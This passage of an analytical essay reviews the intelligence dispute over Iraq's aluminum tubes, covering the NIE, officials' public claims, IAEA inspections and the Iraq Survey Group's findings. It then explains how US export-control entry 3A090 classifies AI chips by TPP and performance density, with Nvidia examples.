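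DOE relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. *Case Study* shows that this evidence was weak. The agencies wrongly wrote in the NIE that many workers at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge program. The workers came from a separate program that had enriched uranium with electromagnets. The "increased" activity at suspect sites was the continuing work of people already there. DOE alone gave significant weight to the African reports, which the CIA withdrew in 2003 after the IAEA found that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forged.

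The officer in charge of the nuclear part of the NIE questioned DOE at the meeting and said later that he had not fully understood its reasoning. Another former senior intelligence officer said that DOE's position had "made sense politically but not substantively." The DOE analyst who attended denied that anyone had politically pressured the department, but he also told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say" Iraq was not restarting its program. Because DOE agreed with the CIA that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, its dissent on the tubes seemed minor.

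The drafters also overstated the strength of some of the evidence. They relied on a single report from a foreign intelligence service when they wrote that Saddam Hussein was personally interested in the tubes, and CIA officers disagreed about what had been said at the meeting behind that report. Analysts later told the commission that, with war approaching, they had leaned toward the worst case, but they did not tell readers of the NIE. By contrast, the CIA had warned readers of a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that its approach was "purposefully aggressive."

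The government already had a body for such technical disputes, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which had advised CIA directors on nuclear questions for decades. The committee offered in spring 2002, and again that summer, to bring the agencies together to discuss the tubes, but it held no such meeting in the weeks before they settled the NIE. The commission attributed this to the short deadline, but the deadline cannot be the whole reason, because the offers came before Durbin's request. In January 2004 Albright told the Union of Concerned Scientists, for its case study *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, that there had been plenty of time for a proper technical ruling.

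The commission left open whether the committee would have changed the outcome but thought it might at least have clarified the dispute. A meeting devoted to the tubes would also have given DOE a chance to show the Nasser 81's dimensions to the agencies that relied on NGIC.

### What officials told the public

US officials presented the centrifuge explanation to the public before the agencies had agreed on a joint judgment. On 8 September 2002, the day before Durbin's request, *The New York Times* quoted unnamed officials saying no other explanation for the tubes was likely. On television that day, Condoleezza Rice said the tubes were suited only to nuclear programs and warned against waiting for proof in the form of a "mushroom cloud." Dick Cheney said Saddam Hussein was trying to acquire the equipment to enrich uranium, "specifically aluminum tubes." Four days later, George W. Bush told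 the UN General Assembly that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon."

Albright writes that the officials spoke as if no one disagreed. They did not mention the rocket or DOE's objections to the centrifuge explanation. Rice's claim also went further than the CIA's papers, since the CIA had conceded in 2001 that it could not rule out a conventional use.

Within days the *Times* reported the dissent, but in a way that favored the CIA. Its 13 September article quoted an official who said that "the best" experts at laboratories like Oak Ridge supported the CIA. Albright had told one of the reporters the opposite. He wrote his own analysis, which *The Washington Post* featured on 19 September. Government scientists he spoke to were nervous about discussing the tubes, and one told him that the president had spoken and that was the end of it.

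Congress heard more of the debate than the public did. DOE, INR and the CIA each presented their views to the intelligence committees in September. Zimmerman helped arrange two classified briefings for the Foreign Relations Committee and its staff. Albright says many of those present came to think the tubes were more likely for rockets, but that most members of Congress heard little of the debate.

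The British government was more careful in its written statements. Its Joint Intelligence Committee judged in March 2002 that the tubes would suit a centrifuge after some modification but that no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear program. The government repeated this caveat in the dossier it published on 24 September, though the dossier still said that Iraq was "almost certainly" seeking the ability to enrich uranium for a weapon. In Parliament that day, Prime Minister Tony Blair mentioned the tubes and their potential use in centrifuges but omitted the caveat. A parliamentary committee found the following year that Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, had tried and failed to get the tubes into the dossier's executive summary.

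Australian analysts seem never to have settled on a view. A parliamentary committee called the assessments by Australia's Office of National Assessments "inconsistent and changeable." Albright, citing the Australian television program *Four Corners*, reports that CIA officials traveled to Australia in late 2001 to strengthen support for the centrifuge explanation. Australian government scientists later examined samples of the tubes and became skeptical.

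In October the US agencies published an unclassified version of the NIE, which stated that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. This wording turned a majority of agencies into a majority of specialists, although Albright found that nearly all the centrifuge specialists who had studied the tubes disagreed with the CIA. The public version had begun as a separate paper that the White House requested in May. According to *Case Study*, officials trying to align the two texts dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the NIE's main conclusions, which made those conclusions sound more certain.

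After the NIE, the CIA still left the matching rocket out of its comparisons, including the table that Joe showed the IAEA in January 2003. Other agencies would normally review a briefing to a UN body, and a DOE expert told Albright that the department had sent corrections and the CIA had ignored them all. Several participants in the debate told Albright that the CIA had also failed to tell senior policymakers that the tubes exactly matched a known rocket. According to press reports, a senior Pentagon official heard in 2002 that the tubes fitted no known Iraqi rocket, a year after DOE had circulated the dimensions.

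Colin Powell knew about the dispute before he spoke to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. IAEA officials had explained their doubts to him in December, and he had told them the tubes were giving him a headache. DOE and INR commented on drafts of his speech. His CIA briefers reportedly told him that Iraq's specifications were so tight that they raised the cost of the tubes without making them more useful for rockets.

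In the speech, Powell said that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and he attributed another view to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves." He did not say that the dissenters included DOE, the department responsible for US centrifuge work, or that Iraq was producing a rocket with casings of exactly these dimensions. He also left out the explanation that the IAEA had by then found for the tight tolerances. Houston Wood, one of the specialists who had rejected the centrifuge explanation, said that hearing US experts grouped with the Iraqis was "like a slap in the face." Powell did tell his audience that experts disagreed, which Rice, Cheney and Bush had not done in September.

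### Competing explanations

The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis. It questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said that political pressure had never made them change a judgment. The dates support them on how the error began, because the CIA had concluded by June 2001 that the tubes were probably for centrifuges, before the attacks of 11 September and more than a year before the campaign for war. The commission's account also explains why the CIA declined to look for the Medusa's specifications, since its analysts considered the question settled.

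The account is less convincing about 2002. An analyst can report an order to change a conclusion, but may not notice that he has become less willing to question one. The CIA official responsible for investigating politicization counted such unintentional distortion as politicization, and interviews are a weak way to detect it. The commission itself found that managers at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In a survey in April 2004, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical branch. These figures suggest an ordinary pressure to conform, though the survey came a year and a half after the NIE. Many analysts also told the commission that they could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion, although INR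 had reached a different one at the time.

Levi stresses technical incompetence. He cites the false match of June 2001 and a DIA paper of August 2001 that listed the wall thickness of Zippe's rotors as 2.8 millimeters, when it was about 1 millimeter. In the NIE, he adds, the agencies compared the tubes' diameter with Zippe's design but their length and thickness with the Beams machine. The tubes therefore did not closely resemble either centrifuge. Levi's explanation fits NGIC best, because its analysts failed at a task within their own specialty.

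But incompetence does not explain why the errors lasted after DOE and the IAEA pointed them out, or why so many favored the centrifuge explanation. Levi reports an exchange that suggests a motive. When the Senate committee asked why DOE had no part in one analysis of the tubes, the CIA's centrifuge expert replied that the CIA had paid for the testing and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

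Albright also blames the CIA, but he argues that administration officials then overstated its case. He notes that polls in early September 2002 showed that Congress and the public were not yet convinced of the need for war, and that nuclear weapons frighten people more than other weapons do. This helps explain why Rice spoke with more certainty on television than the agencies later did in the NIE, where they expressed only "moderate confidence" and recorded two dissents on the tubes. Albright cannot show what she and the others knew on 8 September, and someone who had read only the CIA's papers from August might have believed the claim. He allows that senior officials may not have known the details at first, but argues that they no longer had this excuse by late September, when the press had reported the dissent. His criticism is therefore strongest for Powell's speech, which came after those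 reports.

He also asks whether some agencies voted with the administration because its leaders had already spoken publicly. That could be true of agencies that knew little about centrifuges, but he gives no direct evidence of it. The CIA and the DIA had reached their conclusions in 2001, and DOE and INR dissented on the tubes despite the public statements.

The commission could not settle how far officials had overstated the intelligence, because the order that created it did not authorize it to study how policymakers used intelligence. It also took no testimony under oath and had no authority to blame individuals. Its finding that no one pressed analysts to change their judgments therefore does not clear officials of exaggerating those judgments in public. In April 2005, the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* argued that the lack of an inquiry into the White House also weakened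 the commission's advice that policymakers push the intelligence agencies harder, because no one could say whether too much pushing had caused the problem.

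## How inspectors investigated the tubes and what was found after the war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, and until late 2002 they could not visit the factory that made the Nasser 81 or question the people who had ordered the tubes. They could do both once they resumed work under Security Council Resolution 1441 on 27 November 2002, but the approaching war forced them out less than four months later, on 17 March 2003.

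### From old files to the rocket plant

According to Albright, the IAEA still had extensive files on Iraq's tube purchases of the late 1980s, and its inspectors had seen thousands of those tubes in the 1990s. When they learned of the new order in the early summer of 2001, they quickly recognized the dimensions. They therefore returned to Iraq with a specific explanation to test, that the tubes were for rockets. An idle rocket factory, for example, or purchasing records that described some other product would have counted against it.

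By late January 2003, the inspectors had visited the sites where Iraq made and stored the rockets, taken samples of tubes, questioned staff and begun reading the contracts with the traders. The visits confirmed that the rocket program existed, but the inspectors still had to find out whether the new tubes were for it.

The inspectors relied heavily on documents. In its update of 27 January, the IAEA (2003) distinguished between summaries that Iraqi officials had written in reply to questions and papers that appeared to date from the time of the events, such as minutes and letters. It described these original papers as critical for checking Iraq's declarations. Iraq handed over the rocket's design documents, the minutes of the committees that had changed the design, and the procurement records. Albright adds that the inspectors obtained some of this material during unannounced visits, when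 Iraqi officials had less opportunity to choose what to show.

A separate team of technical experts, customs investigators and computer forensic specialists investigated Iraq's procurement. They visited private and state-owned trading companies and the purchasing departments of factories, where they copied about 4,000 pages and retrieved 100 gigabytes of computer data. The material included tenders, offers, contracts, delivery papers and letters. It covered Iraq's procurement in general, and the IAEA was still analyzing it in April. At the Al Najah company, inspectors found letters showing which countries its partner in Dubai had approached for tubes. Files like these were a useful check on the government's account, because to fake them officials would have had to plant consistent false records in a private trader's office, and foreign suppliers held the other half of the correspondence.

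The interviews were weaker evidence. Resolution 1441 entitled the IAEA to speak to anyone in private, but the first people it asked refused to talk unless an Iraqi official was present. By mid-February four had agreed to talk without an official, though they taped the conversations. A recording protects a witness from false accusations about what he said, but it also lets his superiors check that he kept to the official account. Two people spoke without a tape in late February or early March. In all, the IAEA interviewed 17 people, and it chose both the people and the places. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had gone ahead with interviews under poor conditions because it could compare the answers with other sources.

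Finally, the IAEA gave the evidence to a team of outside specialists in centrifuge manufacturing from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They could draw on what the inspectors had seen of Iraqi industry, which US analysts had been unable to observe. Fewer than a third of the people who had worked on centrifuges before 1991 were still at the company that succeeded their group. Iraq had machines for flow forming, which presses a thick metal blank into a longer, thinner tube. But the machines were of low quality, and the IAEA thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could use them to make aluminum cylinders consistently to the tolerances a centrifuge needs.

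The IAEA carried out 237 nuclear inspections in all, at 148 locations, 27 of them new to the agency. Teams averaging 14 inspectors and other experts entered more than 1,600 buildings, nearly always without notice. The IAEA published no separate figure for its work on the tubes.

One episode suggests that the inspectors also followed leads pointing toward centrifuges. During an inspection connected with the tubes, they found papers about attempts to buy carbon fiber, which Iraq had used for centrifuge rotors before 1991. The IAEA reported in February that the specifications did not appear to suit rotors, and that inspectors had gone to see the fiber in use and taken samples. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the carbon-fiber project was meant to produce combustion chambers for the al Fat'h missile.

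### What the IAEA reported

The IAEA became more confident about the tubes over six weeks, although it never declared the inquiry closed.

| Date | Inspections and locations so far | Finding on the tubes | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | 139 at 106 | Specifications "appear to be consistent" with rockets; tubes "not directly suitable" for centrifuges | Whether Iraq meant to modify them later |
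| 14 February | 177 at 125 | Iraq had indeed been making the rockets | Whether the tubes were for centrifuges; why the tolerances were so tight |
| 7 March | 218 at 141 | No evidence of any use except rockets; a link to centrifuges "not likely" | Further scrutiny |
| April report, covering work to 17 March | 237 at 148 | No evidence of any use except rockets | Further investigation; overall review incomplete |

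The January update also noted that the arms embargo barred the purchase even if the tubes were for rockets. The February statement sounded more doubtful. ElBaradei said the IAEA was "still exploring" a centrifuge use and had asked Iraq to explain the tolerances, which Powell had made a main part of his case nine days earlier.

Over the next three weeks Iraq supplied many more documents, and on 7 March ElBaradei reported that the specialists thought it unlikely that Iraq had sought the tubes for centrifuges, and highly unlikely that it could have managed the "considerable re-design" needed to use them in one. The second conclusion implied that even if Iraq had secretly wanted the tubes for rotors, it would still have faced a long engineering project before they could enrich any uranium.

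The written report in April was more reserved. The IAEA repeated that it had found no evidence of another use, but it left out the judgment that use in centrifuges was unlikely and said it would keep investigating. It had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, but had run out of time to complete its review of the country's nuclear activities as a whole. It estimated that it could have given the Council credible assurance after two or three more months if Iraq had kept cooperating, though some uncertainty would have remained.

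The inspectors could have missed a centrifuge project that existed only on paper. Their radiation surveys and water samples were of little help with the tubes, because centrifuges leave no trace of uranium until someone feeds uranium into them. Better evidence came from the working rocket program the inspectors found, which had its own use for these tubes.

Some of what Iraq told the inspectors was unreliable. An Iraqi letter claiming that the country's old tubes met the new specifications was dated 6 March, the day before ElBaradei addressed the Council. The ISG later captured an Iraqi quality-control document that contradicted this claim. The inspectors also had samples, earlier records and the rockets themselves, so the case for rockets did not depend on the letter.

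### The argument with Washington

The IAEA and the CIA had been arguing about the tubes since July 2001, when Joe, the CIA analyst, went to Vienna with an expert from the US Department of Energy. The IAEA's specialists disputed his engineering arguments and had another explanation in their records. An official told Albright that Joe did not know that Iraq had ordered tubes before or used them in rockets. At that stage, the inspectors claimed at least that the tubes might not be only for centrifuges.

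Joe returned on 22 January 2003, after eight weeks of inspections. By then he knew about the rocket, and he argued that the tubes were "overspecified" for it. Albright, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Joe told the IAEA's experts they were making a serious mistake and dismissed the rocket explanation as a transparent Iraqi lie. His slides were milder, describing the tubes only as unsuited to rockets. A participant told Albright that Joe's spoken claims did not match his slides at this briefing or at others over the previous two years. One critic at the IAEA complained that Joe always came back with the "same answer, no matter what the objections were." ElBaradei gave the Security Council his January findings five days after the second briefing.

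The US government acknowledged the IAEA's findings but did not accept them. After the IAEA gave its first view in early January, White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said the case was still open, according to the Washington Post's *US Claim on Iraqi Nuclear Program Is Called Into Question* (2003). This was a fair reply at the time, since the IAEA had not finished its work. It was also an argument for letting the inspectors continue, and it did not support the certainty US officials had expressed about the tubes in September.

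Powell returned to the technical dispute on 7 March, at the Council meeting where ElBaradei gave his conclusions. He said the material properties and tolerances Iraq required were more exact than usual for rocket casings "by a factor of 50 percent or more." Albright links this figure to the greater strength of 7075 aluminum and objects that the Medusa rocket, which Iraq was copying, used the same alloy. Powell also made this comparison without addressing the IAEA's explanation of why Iraqi committees had changed the tolerances.

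The documents that persuaded the IAEA had little effect on analysts who believed that the rocket was a cover story, because they could treat the minutes and drawings as part of the deception. Some also distrusted the IAEA itself. Albright reports that when certain intelligence analysts heard that the agency disagreed with the CIA, they answered "Well, he's Egyptian," meaning ElBaradei.

One expert suggested to Albright that the seizure in Jordan had made the CIA reluctant to change its assessment. Its operations officers had relied on Joe's analysis, and the United States had pressed China and Jordan to stop the shipment, so admitting that the goods were parts for short-range rockets would have been embarrassing. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Albright has no document to confirm it. The embarrassment was also avoidable, because the shipment broke the arms embargo even if the goods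 were rocket parts.

By March, governments were arguing about much more than the tubes. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the 7 March meeting, Powell attributed Iraq's limited progress to the presence of a large military force. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, opposed open-ended inspections, while France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue. Governments that doubted that Saddam Hussein had decided to disarm could accept a technical finding about the tubes and still support an invasion.

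### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the ISG could read captured documents and question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein's government. But the officials had a new reason to be careful about what they said, because they were now answering to an occupying power that suspected them of weapons work.

The first important witness, Mahdi Obeidi, approached Albright. Obeidi had headed the centrifuge program and had hidden about 200 design drawings, 180 reports and half a dozen centrifuge components since January 1991. The inspectors had suspected that such a collection existed but had never found it, which showed that their searches could miss what a determined person had hidden. Obeidi handed the collection over to the United States. He also said that he knew of no significant effort to restart the program after 1991 and no plan to use the tubes in it. His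 willingness to reveal a real violation made his denial more credible, although he also wanted US help to leave Iraq with his family.

The CIA was slow to accept this. Albright writes that it sent Joe, an analyst whose theory Obeidi contradicted, to question Obeidi and judge whether he was truthful. In October 2003 David Kay told Congress that the ISG had found signs of Iraqi interest in reviving a centrifuge program from 2002 onward. Even if those signs were sound, they began two years after Iraq started looking for the tubes.

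In its September 2004 report, the ISG concluded that Iraq's effort to buy the tubes was "best explained by its efforts to produce 81-mm rockets," as quoted in *Case Study*. Its investigators had looked for a program to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter aluminum rotor and found none. Ja'far, the former head of the nuclear program, told them that making a rotor from such a tube was possible but impractical.

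The ISG also reported several facts that did not fit the rocket explanation neatly. The most troublesome was that Iraq had accepted poorer tubes from its own workshops. In mid-2002, Huwaysh, the head of the Military Industrialization Commission, set up a committee to make the tubes in Iraq. The first attempt failed because the extrusion press at Nasiriyah was too weak for the alloy. Engineers at Tho al-Fiqar then produced about 50 tubes a day by running two flow-forming machines continuously. They packed the tubes in ordinary wooden boxes or just stacked them, although Iraq was demanding careful packing from foreign suppliers. The army approved a design with looser specifications in January 2003, after successful test flights.

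The table compares the limits in the Iraq Survey Group's report. The wall thicknesses are calculated from the two diameters.

| Dimension (mm) | Original Italian rocket | Required of imported tubes after 2000 | Accepted from Iraqi workshops in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81.0, plus 0.4 or minus 0 | 81.0, plus 0 or minus 0.1 | 81.0, plus 0.2 or minus 0.1 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4, plus 0.5 or minus 0 | 74.4, plus 0.1 or minus 0 | 74.4, plus 0.2 or minus 0 |
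| Possible wall thickness | 3.05 to 3.5 | 3.2 to 3.3 | 3.15 to 3.4 |

Under the looser limits, Iraqi-made casings could differ in weight by up to about 150 grams, compared with the 60 grams the committee had allowed in 2000. If the army could accept that variation, Iraq had not needed such exact tubes from abroad. The committee's limits on both diameters were also much tighter than the Italian ones, which undercuts one explanation the ISG heard, that the committee had wanted to return to the original design.

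The locally made tubes still support the rocket explanation. If Iraq had wanted the imported tubes for centrifuges and mentioned rockets only as a disguise, its factory would have had little reason to make rocket bodies around the clock. The factory's output of 50 tubes a day also matched the rate at which Albright says Iraq was assembling rockets.

Iraq's interest in steel complicated the rocket explanation, because a rocket that could use a steel body hardly needed a special aluminum one. About a year before the work on local tubes began, the head of Tho al-Fiqar proposed studying steel. Abd al-Baqi Rashid Shiya, the chairman of the committee of 2000, rejected the idea because it would have required redesigning almost the whole rocket. According to one report, the engineer made some steel tubes in about 2002 anyway and found them too heavy. The attempt shows that Iraqi engineers were looking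 for a substitute rocket body while they could not import aluminum ones, as one would expect if the aluminum tubes were for rockets.

The reported inquiry about 84-millimeter tubes, which were too wide for the rocket's launcher, was potentially more damaging. In mid-2004 a foreign intelligence service reported that someone had asked a potential supplier about them. The ISG investigated but could not establish a clear connection with Iraq or learn what the tubes were for. It added that Iraq already had 500 tons of aluminum shafts 120 millimeters thick, imported before the UN imposed sanctions in 1990, and was using some of them to make rocket tubes. Iraq therefore had metal for wider aluminum rotors, though its poor flow-forming machines would have limited what it could make.

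Some Iraqis doubted the rocket was worth making. Its scatter was reportedly about twice that of Iraq's 122-millimeter rocket, and many engineers wanted to drop it in favor of a 107-millimeter one. This made an order for more than 100,000 tubes look strange. Huwaysh and the committee's chairman said the military wanted the 81-millimeter rocket because it already had the launchers.

Iraq kept seeking tubes built to strict specifications even after the army approved the looser design. In late 2002 or early 2003 an engineer gave the strict requirements to a Syrian company, Awad Amora, and captured documents show the deal was still under negotiation when the war began. General Husam Muhammad Amin, who headed the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, reportedly grew nervous about buying goods on the UN's nuclear list and raised this with Huwaysh. Huwaysh dated the open bid to 2002.

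The ISG attributed much of this behavior to fear and poor administration. Huwaysh demanded quick results and insisted on approving every design change himself. When he heard that the workshops were producing 50 tubes a day, he reportedly told them to double it. Strict requirements for foreign suppliers protected the engineers, who could go to prison until they had repaid the cost of rejected parts. The army also approved the looser drawings only at about the time of the Syrian negotiations, probably too late for anyone to send them to suppliers.

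This account is plausible but hard to test, because fear and bad management can explain almost any inconsistent decision. It also relies heavily on the word of former officials, who sometimes contradicted each other. Stronger evidence for the ISG's verdict comes from the rockets, the matching dimensions and the failure to find any centrifuge design that used the tubes. The unexplained details mostly concern why Iraq wanted such high-quality tubes. Apart from the 84-millimeter inquiry, none of them suggests a different use.

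### What an Additional Protocol would have allowed

The IAEA had far greater powers in Iraq than it has in most countries. Under its monitoring plan, inspectors could go to any site without notice, and Iraq had to report regularly on its activities, imports and exports. Resolution 1441 added the right to interview people in private, inside or outside Iraq. Inspectors were still arranging the first interviews abroad when they had to leave.

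An Additional Protocol gives the IAEA much narrower rights. The model text, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, lets inspectors visit declared locations and check for undeclared nuclear activities, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The table shows how it applies to a state with a conventional rocket plant where no nuclear work has been declared.

| Step in the investigation | Iraq, 2002–2003 | Under an Additional Protocol |
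|---|---|---|
| Compare the order with earlier records | Yes | Yes, but the IAEA would probably have no records of rocket tubes |
| Visit the rocket plant | Any time, without notice | With notice, to take environmental samples; the state may offer another location if it cannot give access |
| Obtain drawings and committee minutes | Yes | By request; no general right to papers on conventional weapons |
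| Search trading companies and copy their computer files | Yes | No general right |
| Take tubes away for testing | Yes | Only if the state agrees |
| Interview engineers in private | A legal right, though witnesses resisted | No such right |
| Consult outside centrifuge specialists | Yes | Yes |

Environmental sampling, the protocol's main means of reaching an undeclared site, would have been of little use here. Inspectors wipe surfaces and test the wipes for traces of nuclear material, but unused aluminum tubes carry none, whatever their buyer intends.

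The protocol also lets inspectors seek access through trade reports. An exporting state must report sales of centrifuge rotor tubes, and the IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the purchase and request access to the place where the tubes went. But this works only if the exporter classifies the goods as "especially designed or prepared" for a centrifuge. A supplier who thought it was selling rocket parts would report nothing, and inspectors could not use this route to check whether the supplier was right.

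Inspectors could still have used information from other governments, asked the state for an explanation and had specialists compare the tubes with known rockets and centrifuges. The IAEA can also request a special inspection under a state's ordinary safeguards agreement, though it has very rarely done so. A government that wanted to clear itself could also voluntarily open the rocket plant and its files.

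Even Iraq, which had no legal right to refuse, cooperated much more fully once war was close. ElBaradei said on 7 March that growing international pressure might explain Iraq's recent improvement, particularly in allowing private interviews and supplying evidence. A state bound only by the protocol could probably have withheld the rocket's drawings and committee minutes without breaking any rule.

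## How an AI chip near a numerical threshold is classified

The IAEA could start its work in Iraq from an agreed list of items that the country had to declare. No such list appears to be in force for AI hardware, because no known agreement requires governments to report their AI chips to inspectors. The nearest working example is the US export control on advanced chips, which sets limits on computing speed much as the aluminum entry set limits on strength and diameter. Exporters need a US license to send matching chips to certain countries, but the control does not require countries that hold such chips to declare them to inspectors.

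The entry is 3A090 on the Commerce Department's control list. The department created it in October 2022, along with entry 4A090 for computers containing such chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original conditions with two simpler paragraphs. The thresholds below come from the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted the entry in February of that year.

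Later amendments mostly concern who may ship the chips, where, and on what evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule of November 2026, withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had never been in use. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the significant changes by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists no change to the thresholds.

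### Computing speed and die area

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate operation and write it D = A × B + C. The entry's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 is there because makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations in their data sheets. An exporter can therefore multiply the data-sheet figure by the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, he adds up their results.

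In its technical notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP. Shorter numbers are less precise, but many chips can process twice as many of them when the length is halved, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that gain.

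The second measure, performance density, relates speed to size:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The die area used to calculate density is measured in square millimeters and includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in advanced chips. A limit on speed alone would let a buyer replace one fast chip with several smaller ones, each below the limit. The density limit covers small chips that do a lot of computing for their size.

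| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips in the second paragraph fall in what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls a "gray zone," in which an exporter may be able to notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a license. Neither paragraph covers a chip that was not designed or marketed for data centers, unless its TPP is 4,800 or more.

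The fastest unrestricted data-center chip with a single die has to combine a very large die with a modest speed. The machines that print circuits onto silicon normally expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, so a die cannot be much larger than 858 square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters to bring its density below 1.6, so a single-die chip must stay under 2,400. A chip just under that level still needs a die of nearly 750 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2.

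### Six Nvidia chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has sold products far above these limits and others just below them. The speeds and areas in the table come from Nvidia's product literature, except that the H20 figures are those widely reported in the press and the RTX 4090D's speed is calculated from its number of processor cores and its clock rate. All speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

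| Chip | Speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Position under the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (server module) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Covered by 3A090.a |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Covered by 3A090.a |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Covered by 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside both paragraphs |
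| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Covered by 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside, as a gaming card |

The H100 is easy to classify. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800, and no plausible argument about measurement would bring it under. An independent estimate in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* is nearly the same. The analyst Divyansh Kaushik said the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries was equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s, which works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

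Under the rule of October 2022, a chip matched the entry only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. To avoid the rule, Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market, keeping the A100's arithmetic speed but cutting the exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second.

In 2023 the bureau replaced the exchange rate with performance density, which brought the A800 back under control although the chip had not changed. Its TPP of 4,992 is 4 percent above the new limit, and its density is about 2 percent above the limit of 5.92. The drafters may well have set both numbers with the A100 in mind.

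Nvidia then made the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. The chip does not match 3A090.a, which an exporter would check first, because its TPP is below 4,800 and its density is below 5.92. Its TPP is 32 points, or just over 1 percent, too low for 3A090.b.1. Its TPP is high enough for 3A090.b.2, but its density of 2.9 is below the required 3.2. The H20 reportedly has the same large die as the H100, with much of the processor switched off. The whole die counts toward the area used to calculate density, so the unused silicon helped keep the H20 outside the entry.

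The H20 was better for some AI work than one would expect from its TPP. When a language model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's stored values from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate. The H20's memory can reportedly deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licenses for H20 sales to China because of the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The H20 fell outside the entry's numerical limits, so the government used its separate power over end use.

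The RTX 4090 is a 2022 gaming card that Nvidia did not design around either rule. It came under control in 2023 because its TPP exceeds 4,800, the level at which chips outside data centers lose their exemption. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which has about 11% fewer active cores and a TPP of 4,707. The RTX 4090D still exceeds the density limit in 3A090.a.2, so it would match the entry if Nvidia sold the same chip for data centers.

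The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so it remains controlled under 3A090.a. However, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered some exports of it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. This policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's figures. The regulators appear to have set the limits to include chips already on the market. Nvidia's next generation, the B200, has a TPP of roughly 36,000, well above the limit.

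### How people can still dispute the measurement

The H100 would be controlled on almost any reading of the entry, but the RTX 4090D is only 2 percent below a limit, so its classification can depend on exactly how someone measures the chip.

The technical notes use a chip's theoretical peak performance, calculated by multiplying the number of processing units by the operations each can do per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. The RTX 4090D has 114 groups of cores, each able to do 512 multiply-accumulate operations per tick on 16-bit numbers, and an advertised maximum of 2.52 billion ticks per second. This gives about 147 MacTOPS and a TPP of 4,707. Real programs run more slowly because the processor often waits for data, but under the notes, a maker can't object that the peak exaggerates what its customers get.

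The clock rate is harder to settle. The notes require the maximum "theoretically possible" but also assume that this is the highest value the maker claims "in annual or brochure" ("annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual"). Graphics cards often run faster than advertised when power and temperature allow, and a clock only 2 percent faster would take the RTX 4090D past 4,800. The card is therefore under the limit at its advertised clock rate, but could be over it if "theoretically possible" is read literally.

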